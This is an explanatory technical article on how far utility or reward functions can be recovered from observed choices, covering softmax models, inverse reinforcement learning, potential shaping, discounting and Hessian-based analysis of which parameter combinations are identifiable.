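# Identifiability of utility functions from observed behaviour: which combinations of parameters can be recovered

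## Working back from choices to a utility function

The identifiability of a utility function is how fully an observer can recover it from an agent's choices. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Its utility function assigns a number to each option or outcome, with higher numbers for what the agent values more. The observer sees the choices but not the numbers, and many different sets of numbers can lead to the same choices. The observer can therefore usually recover only some combinations of the numbers.

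The problem arises wherever people study decisions using records of past choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist studying how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist trying to understand a mouse's motivations.

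### From utilities to choices

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a train that takes 20 minutes and costs 5 dollars and a bus that takes 40 minutes and costs 2 dollars. Travel time and price are features, or measurable properties of the options, and the commuter's feature weights determine how much each feature affects utility. If each minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1 and each dollar spent lowers it by 0.5, the train has a utility of −4.5 and the bus −5.

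A strict maximiser with these weights would take the train every day. Real choices vary, and the usual model of this variation is softmax choice, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β × value). The parameter β is called the choice sensitivity or inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent comes closer to strict maximisation. With β = 1, the commuter takes the train with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

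Many choices also affect which choices come next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action in each state), a reward function and a discount factor. The reward r(s, a) is the utility the agent gets in one step from taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) shrinks rewards for every step of delay, and the agent cares about the discounted sum. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

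Write θ for the list of reward parameters. When the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, so that r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), these parameters are the feature weights. Three equations then lead from θ to the choice probabilities:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s')$$

$$V_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,b)\big)}$$

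Here T is the dynamics. Q is the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V is the value of a state, a smoothed maximum of Q over the available actions. The last line is the softmax rule applied to Q.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive these equations from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of its policy. Economists explain the same behaviour with an agent that always chooses the option it values most, but whose valuations shift at each moment because of random taste shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of matching scale, both accounts give the same policy and the same distribution of observed states and actions, so an observer cannot distinguish the two agents from such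 records, however many there are.

### From choices back to utilities

Inverse inference runs the map backwards, from observed choices to θ. When the choices are sequential, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. The usual tool is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed actions under a particular θ:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The dynamics also contribute factors to the likelihood, but if the observer knows the dynamics, these factors do not depend on θ and cancel when comparing values of θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes L. A Bayesian observer instead multiplies a prior distribution over θ by the likelihood and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution, as Ramachandran and Amir did in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Where many values of θ fit equally well, the posterior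 spreads over all of them, while a maximum-likelihood algorithm may return one without indicating that the others exist. But the observed behaviour does not distinguish between these values, so their relative weights in the posterior come entirely from the prior.

The commuter shows how this happens. Suppose an observer knows that β = 1 and sees the train win on 62% of a very large number of mornings. That frequency implies a utility difference of 0.5 between train and bus. The train saves 20 minutes and costs 3 dollars more, so

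20 × (weight on a minute) − 3 × (weight on a dollar) = 0.5.

The true weights, 0.1 and 0.5, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.175 and 1, and 0.025 and 0. The last pair describes a commuter who does not care about money. The observer therefore knows one combination of the weights precisely but cannot determine either weight. If the railway halved its fare, the commuter's new habits would give a second equation, and the observer could solve for both weights.

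### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter can be unidentifiable for structural or practical reasons. *Identifiability investigation of within-host models of acute virus infection* defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if unlimited data without measurement error would determine it uniquely. Under the softmax rule, even such data cannot separate the scale of the rewards from β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A parameter is practically identifiable if real data, which *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* calls "invariably incomplete and noisy", determine it precisely enough to be useful. For example, if someone takes the train on six of ten mornings, the data are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 30% to above 80%.

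Cao and colleagues separate these obstacles by splitting inverse inference into two tasks. The observer first estimates the policy by counting, since the share of visits to state s on which the agent takes action a converges to π(a | s) with long enough observation. The observer then infers the reward from the policy. Any ambiguity that remains once the policy is fully known is structural, and further counting cannot remove it.

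Whether parameters are structurally identifiable depends on the kind of data, however. The commuter's two weights are structurally unidentifiable from one pair of fares but identifiable from two. Amin and Singh make a similar distinction for sequential problems. They call ambiguity representational when no choice of environment could remove it, and experimental when the observed environment does not distinguish two reward functions that another environment would.

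Counting only the parameters that can be identified individually can understate what an observer knows. *Parameter estimation and identifiability in a neural population model for electro-cortical activity* fits a brain model with 22 unknown parameters to electrical recordings from 82 people. The model doesn't involve utilities, but the problem has the same mathematical form. Only one parameter was identifiable by itself, but about five combinations of parameters were.

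A parameter can escape recovery in three ways.

- Exact degeneracy: a change in the parameters leaves every observable choice probability exactly as it was. A diner who gets free bread with every dish will order the same dishes whatever the bread is worth to them.
- High correlation with another parameter: the effect of changing one parameter is almost the same as the effect of changing another. If faster routes nearly always cost more, a commuter who keeps taking the slow one may be thrifty or may just not mind the time.
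- Insensitivity: the parameter barely affects behaviour in the situations observed. A shopper's dislike of an ingredient that hardly any product contains will leave almost no trace in the shopping basket.

Exact degeneracy is a structural failure. *Parameter inference for stochastic reaction models of ion channel gating* calls a parameter structurally unidentifiable if adjusting the others can fully compensate for any change in it. In sequential problems, the degeneracies include a large family known as potential shaping, which redistributes reward between states without altering the policy. Correlation and insensitivity are usually practical failures. More data of the same kind helps, but the observer may need an enormous amount of it, and a few well-chosen new situations can help more. Extreme correlation or insensitivity becomes an exact degeneracy, as when every extra minute saved costs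 exactly the same number of dollars.

### Origins of the problem

Control theory usually starts from a performance criterion and derives the best controller for it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding the criteria for which a given control law is optimal. The NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) lists the restrictions he placed on the problem. The system and the control law are both linear, the system's coefficients are constant, there is a single control variable, the controller can measure every state variable directly, and the performance criterion is a quadratic cost. Kalman also required that the control input be able to move the system from any state to any other, and that every change of state affect the control.

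Without these restrictions the question would be trivial, because, as Obermayer and Muckler point out, an analyst could write down a loss function that makes any control system optimal, including an unstable one. They wanted to use the method to find out what, if anything, a human operator optimises when steering a vehicle. They computed the cost weights under which published mathematical models of human operators would be optimal. Some of the models fitted the theory badly, and Obermayer and Muckler called their data inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with operators who optimise.

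Economists took up the question in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on static choices, where the outcome follows immediately, and Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of firms' demand for labour over time. Work on dynamic discrete choice followed. In 1987 John Rust estimated the costs behind decisions about when to replace bus engines by solving the agent's decision problem for each candidate set of parameters. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to calculate differences in value directly from choice probabilities, and Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 which features of the reward those probabilities do not determine.

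In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Ng and Russell assumed an agent who always acts optimally, and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Each observed action shows only that no other action would have been better, so it gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, since it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. A computer can find this function efficiently, but the behaviour does not show that it is the agent's own.

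The observer can learn more when the agent follows a softmax rule, because how often the agent takes the worse option shows how much worse it is. The inequalities then become equations like those in the commuter example, and most of the later theory of identifiability relies on these equations.

### Predicting the agent here and elsewhere

How much of the utility function an observer needs to recover depends on the purpose. To predict or imitate the agent in the same setting, the observer needs only the policy, so any parameters that reproduce the choice probabilities will do. For example, the algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

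Predicting choices in a new setting requires knowing more about the utility function than predicting them in the old one. Suppose the train fare rises from 5 dollars to 7. The three sets of weights that agreed on a 62% share for the train now disagree. The true weights (0.1 and 0.5) imply 38%, the weights 0.175 and 1 imply 18%, and the set with no weight on money still implies 62%. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model fitted to the old rules will mislead anyone planning a change. An observer who means to act for the agent also needs this extra knowledge. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that acts on a person's behalf through a series of tasks and tries to minimise how many times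 it surprises that person by choosing worse than they would have.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure imitation and recovery separately for softmax agents whose rewards are linear in known features. They measure imitation by the divergence between the agent's distribution of trajectories and the one the estimated reward produces. They measure recovery by the squared error in θ, with each direction of error weighted by the curvature of the fitting loss (its Hessian matrix). For the estimator they study, the bounds on both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories (for imitation, this is the error beyond that of the best reward in the class). But errors in directions that have no effect on behaviour get a weight of zero, so the recovery error can shrink quickly even if the estimator never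 recovers some combinations of the reward weights.

An observer can sometimes predict an agent's actions in new states without knowing its utility function. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study an agent with Kalman's quadratic costs that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The observer sees only those first steps. The agent's action is always a linear function of the state plus a constant, so any cost function that reproduces the observed actions must give the right action at every state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the observed states. With one state variable and one control, two distinct observed states are enough to predict the agent's action at every state, even when the cost has three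 unknown parameters and no amount of data could recover them all. The guarantee covers new states only under the same dynamics and planning horizon. In numerical experiments with other horizons, predictions stayed accurate despite noise in the observations.

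## Exact degeneracies: different utilities, identical behaviour

A small example shows how easily different reward functions can produce identical behaviour.

An agent starts in state S, where it can take action L, which leads to state A, or action R, which leads to state B. A and B each offer a single action, and then the episode ends. The agent discounts by 0.9 per step and follows the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 1. Its reward function consists of four numbers: r(S,L), r(S,R), r(A) and r(B). Since the agent has nothing to decide in A or B, the only behaviour to observe is how often it takes L. That depends on the difference in value between the two actions:

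$$D = r(S,L) - r(S,R) + 0.9\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad P(L) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

An observer who sees the agent take L 73% of the time can conclude that D = 1. All of the following reward functions fit.

| r(S,L) | r(S,R) | r(A) | r(B) | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | enjoys taking L |
| 0 | 0 | 1.111 | 0 | enjoys being in A |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | dislikes taking R |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.111 | dislikes being in B |
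| −5 | 0 | 6.667 | 0 | dislikes L but puts up with it to reach A |

The observer can recover only one combination of the four rewards, and the other three dimensions are null directions. The observer cannot even tell whether the agent prefers A to B.

### Constants and scale

The simplest degeneracy is an added constant. In an environment that runs forever, adding c to every reward raises the value of every action in every state by c/(1 − γ). The softmax rule depends only on differences between values, so the policy stays the same. The constant also cancels in the example, because both routes take two steps. If R ended the episode at once, adding 1 to every reward would raise the value of L by 1.9 and the value of R by 1, so the agent would take L more often. A constant therefore leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how many rewards it collects.

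An observer also cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the choice sensitivity β using behaviour alone. In the example, an observer who does not know β can infer from a frequency of 73% only that β × D = 1, which gives the sign of D but not its size. Researchers usually fix β, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, where they set it to 1 and express all rewards in the resulting units. This convention is harmless for one agent, but it makes comparisons between agents hard to interpret, since a person with larger estimated rewards may care more or may choose more consistently.

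### Potential shaping

Most of the null directions in sequential problems come from potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state (and zero to any state that ends the episode), and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

Under this change, an agent that moves to state s′ loses γΦ(s′) in reward immediately and gains Φ(s′) one step later. Discounted to the time of the move, the later gain is worth γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only the potential of the starting state is left, which the agent cannot change.

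For softmax agents, Kang gives a short proof. If Φ(s) is added to the value of every action in state s, the resulting values solve the value equations for the new reward. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by exp(βΦ(s)), which cancels, so the action probabilities don't change.

In the example, a potential of 1.111 at A turns the first row of the table into the second. It adds 1.111 to r(A) and subtracts 0.9 × 1.111 = 1 from r(S,L). The potentials of S, A and B can be chosen independently, which accounts for all three null directions. The added constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential. Similarly, a hiker who climbs the same hill every weekend may enjoy the climb or the view from the top. If every climb ends at the view, the choice to climb is no evidence for one over the other.

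### Unreachable states and averaged outcomes

If the agent can never reach a state, the record contains no choices made there, so the rewards in that state can take any values. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that an observer can recover the whole reward function only if every state is accessible.

A related ambiguity arises when the reward depends on which state an action leads to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls it S′-redistribution. The agent's choice depends only on the average reward over the possible next states, so any change that preserves this average leaves behaviour the same. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket that wins one time in a hundred. A reward of 100 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so we cannot tell from the purchase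 whether the buyer wants the prize or just likes to play. Rewards for impossible transitions do not affect the average at all.

Analyses that write the reward as r(s, a) have already averaged it over next states, so they do not show the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Averaging loses nothing while the transition probabilities stay fixed, but how the reward is divided among next states matters once those probabilities change.

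An agent may also constantly experience a reward that no observer can measure. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers state variables, such as the weather, that change regardless of the agent's actions or the other variables. A love of sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect choice. The paper proves that if a problem contains such a variable, the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of agents who share that reward, even if the variable behaves differently in their environments.

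### All the rewards that fit a softmax policy

Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, for a softmax agent, potential shaping is the whole of the ambiguity. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, the dynamics, the discount factor and β, and that rewards depend on the state and action. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives (1/β) log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

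$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Any reward function that produces the policy π must therefore have this form, where V is its own value function. The theorem also shows that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward function that produces π and has v as its value function.

To check this, suppose that v gives the values of the next states. The value of action a in state s is then the reward plus γ times the average of v over the next states, which comes to (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these values over the actions is

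$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp\Big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta\, v(s)\Big) = v(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the value equation for this reward. No other function does. If there were two solutions, putting both through the right-hand side of the equation would shrink the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. But solutions come out of the equation unchanged, so the gap must be zero. The function v is therefore the true value function, and the softmax rule gives back π.

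Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The k action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent, and the whole policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for the value of each state. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves per square, behaviour fixes 300 numbers out of 400. With two actions per state, it fixes half. In the S-A-B example, S gives one number, A and B give none, and the free numbers are the values of the three states.

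The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to (1/β) log π(a | s). In the example, L then has a reward of −0.313, R has −1.313, and A and B have zero. With this reward every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. Any softmax policy, even that of a farsighted agent, is therefore also the policy of an agent that cares only about immediate rewards. The observer cannot separate the immediate reward of an action from the value of the states it leads to.

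Some quantities are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that one of these is the difference in expected reward between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the difference. An observer who cannot identify the agent's reward function can therefore still calculate how much worse off the agent would be, by its own standards, under another policy in the same environment. Identifying the reward itself requires other data, such as the same agent's choices under different dynamics, which Cao and colleagues show can determine it up to a constant.

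### Why a perfect optimiser reveals less

An agent who makes no mistakes can be harder to learn from than one who makes some. If the agent in the example takes L every time because L is better, the observer learns only that D is at least zero, so the rewards that fit fill half of the four-dimensional space. The softmax agent's 73% restricts them to a three-dimensional slice of that space.

For a fixed policy, Ng and Russell's inequalities are linear in the rewards, so the rewards that satisfy them form a cone, meaning that the set contains every positive multiple of each member and the sum of any two members. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the rewards that are consistent with the observed behaviour the feasible set, and defines it by these inequalities for optimal agents and by exact choice probabilities for softmax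 agents. One member of the cone describes an agent whose only goal is to act as it did, because it gives the agent 1 for each action it was seen to take and 0 for every other action.

The rewards that fit an optimal policy have a form much like the one in Theorem 1:

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - g(s,a)$$

Here g(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best action, so it is zero for the best actions and can be any positive number for the others. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one such reward function to another an optimality-preserving transformation. A softmax agent's behaviour also leaves v free, but it fixes the last term at −(1/β) log π(a | s).

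Noise is informative only when it depends on the rewards. An agent that takes its best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random makes a disastrous mistake as often as a trivial one, so its mistakes add nothing to what an optimal agent's choices would show. Softmax mistakes can also be too rare to use. With D = 1 and β = 10, the agent in the example would take R about once in 22,000 choices. The observer could still recover D from unlimited data, but a realistic record would probably contain no mistakes.

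### What other kinds of data leave open

An observer can learn about rewards from choices in an environment, comparisons of whole trajectories, or a score for each trajectory. Skalse and colleagues compare these sources by treating each one as a function from reward functions to data. Each source has an invariance partition, which puts two reward functions in the same group exactly when they yield the same data. With unlimited data, the observer finds the group that contains the true reward function but learns nothing about which member it is.

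Skalse and colleagues work out the partition for several sources by listing the changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that mixes equally between its best actions | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Policy of a softmax agent with known β | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
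| Exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons between lotteries over trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons, and also multiplying all rewards by a positive number |

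The conditions on starting states arise because potential shaping changes a trajectory's total reward by an amount that depends only on the potential of its first state. If the observer sees total rewards, that potential must be zero for the shaping to go undetected. If the observer sees only comparisons, the amount cancels as long as all starting states have the same potential. The last two rows differ because a noisy comparison depends on the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign. People who are almost evenly split between two trajectories must value them almost equally. If everyone always picks the better trajectory, the scale can't be recovered because the choices depend only on the sign.

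The same method shows when ambiguity matters. Anything the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy, also divides reward functions into groups that give the same result. If every set of reward functions that the data cannot tell apart lies inside one of these groups, the ambiguity does not affect the result. A softmax agent's policy is therefore enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because potential shaping and S′-redistribution never change which policies are optimal. An optimal agent's policy is not enough to predict a softmax agent, because it does not show how much better one action is than another. Further processing of the data cannot reduce the ambiguity, but a second source can if it distinguishes reward functions that the first does not.

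### Agents that discount differently

These results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Many behavioural studies find that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, which weights a reward after t steps by 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that discount hyperbolically, in environments where every episode ends within a bounded number of steps.

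Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Before buying, the agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. After buying, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. A naive agent therefore buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and does not buy.

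For softmax versions of both agents, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. As before, the value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, but no simple formula gives the matching change in rewards, so the observer has to work it out backwards from the end of the episode. They also prove that in nearly every such environment, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds unless the exponential discount factor equals the agent's own discount over the first step.

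The S-A-B example shows why. With k = 1, a hyperbolic agent weights the rewards in A and B by 0.5. A reward of 1 for L, with the rest zero, gives D = 1. So does a reward of 3 for L and −4 for A, since 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Someone who then uses a discount factor of 0.9 to plan for the agent will choose L under the first reward function. Under the second, L is worth 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6, so the planner will choose R.

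The same thing would happen with an exponential agent if the planner used a discount factor different from the agent's. But for a hyperbolic agent, no exponential discount factor matches at every delay. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may be unable to capture such an agent's preferences. How serious this is depends on whether exponential discounting is the right standard for judging what is good for a person who discounts differently.

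### Restricting the form of the reward

Observers rarely let every state and action have its own unrelated reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s, a), allows far fewer changes to it and rules out most potential-shaping changes. Suppose the agent in the example cares only about climbing and berries. L involves a climb, A has two berries and B has one. The choice then depends on (weight on the climb) + 0.9 × (weight on a berry), which leaves one null direction instead of three. If the observer also knows that the agent gives climbing zero weight, the weight on a berry must be 1.111. The gain is greater in larger problems. The maze with 100 squares and four moves yields 300 equations, while a reward with five features has only five weights to find.

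A change δ in the weights is invisible exactly when δ·φ(s, a) has the form of a potential-shaping term:

$$\delta \cdot \varphi(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

The true weights θ do not appear in this condition, so the null directions are the same whatever the agent values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for softmax agents that act for a fixed number of steps, including agents with infinitely many states and actions.

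Behaviour reveals nothing about the weights on some features. For example, an observer might model a traveller as valuing progress, measured as the current distance to the destination minus the discounted distance after the next move. This is a potential-shaping term, with distance as the potential, so its weight can take any value without changing the traveller's choices.

Other restrictions can also reduce or remove the ambiguity. Kang shows that if rewards depend only on the state, the observer can recover them up to a constant as long as the agent's actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. A deadline can help if rewards do not change over time and the observer knows the final payoff. The agent's last choice then depends only on immediate rewards and that payoff, while its earlier choices also depend on what comes later, so comparing these choices can separate immediate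 rewards from future value. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic dynamics, this recovers the reward up to a constant if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and acts for at least d + 1 steps. If rewards may change at every step, each step has its own set of free state values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this larger ambiguity by assuming that the rewards are sparse or have low rank, meaning roughly that they are built from few elements.

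All of these gains come from the assumptions, and the observed choices may not show whether those assumptions are true. If the agent in the example enjoys taking L for its own sake, an observer who assumes that the agent cares only about berries will fit the data perfectly and conclude that the agent likes berries.

### A limit for controllers

Optimal behaviour generally yields only inequalities, but it yields equations when the agent has a continuous control, such as a driver's steering wheel. The equations hold because, at the best setting of the control, a small movement either way makes no first-order difference to the cost. There may still be too few independent equations to identify all the parameters.

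Jin and colleagues show this for their replanning agent with quadratic costs. With one state variable x and one control u, the agent's action is always u = Mx + b, so the cost parameters affect behaviour only through M and b. If the cost has three unknown parameters, the matrix of derivatives of the actions with respect to them has rank at most two, however many states the observer sees. The parameters can therefore be changed in at least one direction without affecting behaviour, at least to first order.

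With n state variables and m controls, the agent's rule contains m(n + 1) numbers, so the observer can uniquely recover at most that many parameters. The limit falls to mn if the cost has no linear terms, because the constant b is then zero. For example, with four state variables, one control and no linear terms, the quadratic cost on the states has ten separate coefficients, but the agent's rule contains only four numbers. The number of observations also limits what can be recovered, since each observed action supplies only m numbers.

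If the quadratic costs are known but the linear costs are not, the linear costs shift the agent's action by the same amount in every state, so a single exact observation provides everything that can be learned about them. There are n + m unknown linear costs and the shift has only m components, which leaves at least n null directions.

### Normalisation

To report a single reward function, researchers often add a convention that only one member of the set satisfies. Economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and set its reward to zero. Ratios of choice probabilities give the value of every other action relative to the anchor. The anchor's known reward then gives one equation for the value of each state, and these equations determine the n numbers that behaviour leaves free. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference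 policy. For example, if the reference policy is uniform and the average is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

In the S-A-B example, anchoring at R and at the only action in A and in B gives r(S,L) = 1 and zero for everything else. Making the rewards in each state sum to zero gives 0.5 for L, −0.5 for R, and zero for A and B. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour, and both would be wrong about an agent that takes L because it likes A.

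Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit which policies the model can fit, and for the same reason it adds no information about the agent. With enough data the normalised rewards can have very narrow confidence intervals, but these reflect only uncertainty about the policy and the dynamics, and are calculated assuming the anchor is correct. An anchor is evidence about the agent only when there is an independent reason to believe it, such as an outside option that really is worth nothing to the agent, or separate measurements of the reference actions' rewards.

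## How the Hessian of the likelihood reveals the recoverable subspace

Some changes to the parameters don't affect behaviour at all, and others affect it too little to show in a realistic record. An observer can find both kinds by measuring how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best estimate in different directions.

### Curvature at the best fit

Let ℓ(θ) = −log L(θ) be the negative log-likelihood and θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate, where ℓ is lowest. The slope of ℓ at θ̂ is zero in every direction, so the first thing that matters for a small change δ in the parameters is the curvature:

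$$\ell(\hat\theta + \delta) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The Hessian H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of ℓ with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ. If changing the best-fit parameters by δ gives δᵀHδ = 4, the observed choices are e², or about 7.4, times less probable under the changed parameters than under the best fit. If δᵀHδ = 0, the two sets of parameters fit equally well, at least to second order.

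Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions v for which Hv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Any change δ splits into amounts c₁, c₂, … along these eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and δᵀHδ = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …. This sum has no cross terms, so a move along one eigenvector cannot offset a move along another. The original parameters usually do have cross terms, which is why a change in one can offset a change in another. The entries of each eigenvector v are also the coefficients of a combination of parameters, v·θ.

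The negative log-likelihood adds up over choices, so H grows in proportion to the number of choices n. Write H = nI, where I is the average information per choice, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of I. Near its peak the likelihood is then approximately

$$L(\theta) \propto \prod_i \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\lambda_i c_i^2\right)$$

Each factor is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(nλᵢ). For a Bayesian observer with a flat prior, this is the remaining uncertainty about the combination vᵢ·θ. In the standard theory of maximum likelihood, it is also the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value in repeated samples of n choices:

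$$\mathrm{SE}(v_i\cdot\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\lambda_i}}$$

Halving a standard error takes four times as many choices. A direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller needs a hundred times as many choices for the same precision. A direction with an eigenvalue of zero has an infinite standard error. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) point out in *Identification* that an unidentified parameter has no consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true value as the data accumulate.

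The squared standard error of any other combination a·θ, including a single parameter, is the sum of (a·vᵢ)²/(nλᵢ) over all the eigenvectors. A parameter with even a modest share in a weak direction therefore takes on much of that direction's uncertainty.

### The information in one softmax choice

For softmax choice, the Hessian has a simple form. Suppose the agent chooses among options with features φ₁, φ₂, …, and that option a has utility θ·φₐ. If the agent takes a, the negative log-likelihood of that choice is

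$$-\log p_a = \log \sum_b \exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\varphi_b) - \beta\,\theta\cdot\varphi_a$$

Differentiating once gives β(φ̄ − φₐ), where φ̄ is the average of the features weighted by the choice probabilities. Differentiating again gives

$$I = \beta^2 \sum_b p_b\,(\varphi_b - \bar\varphi)(\varphi_b - \bar\varphi)^\top$$

which is β² times the covariance matrix of the features under the choice probabilities. The chosen option appeared only in a term linear in θ, so it has dropped out. The Hessian is the same whichever option the agent took, and therefore equals its own expected value, the Fisher information.

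A choice thus carries information only about features in which the options differ. An option that the agent almost never takes contributes little, however unusual its features. With two options whose features differ by d, the formula becomes

$$I = \beta^2\,p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top$$

where p is the probability of taking the first option. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at indifference, where it is 0.25. When the agent takes one option 95% of the time, it is 0.0475, so five such choices carry about as much information as one close call.

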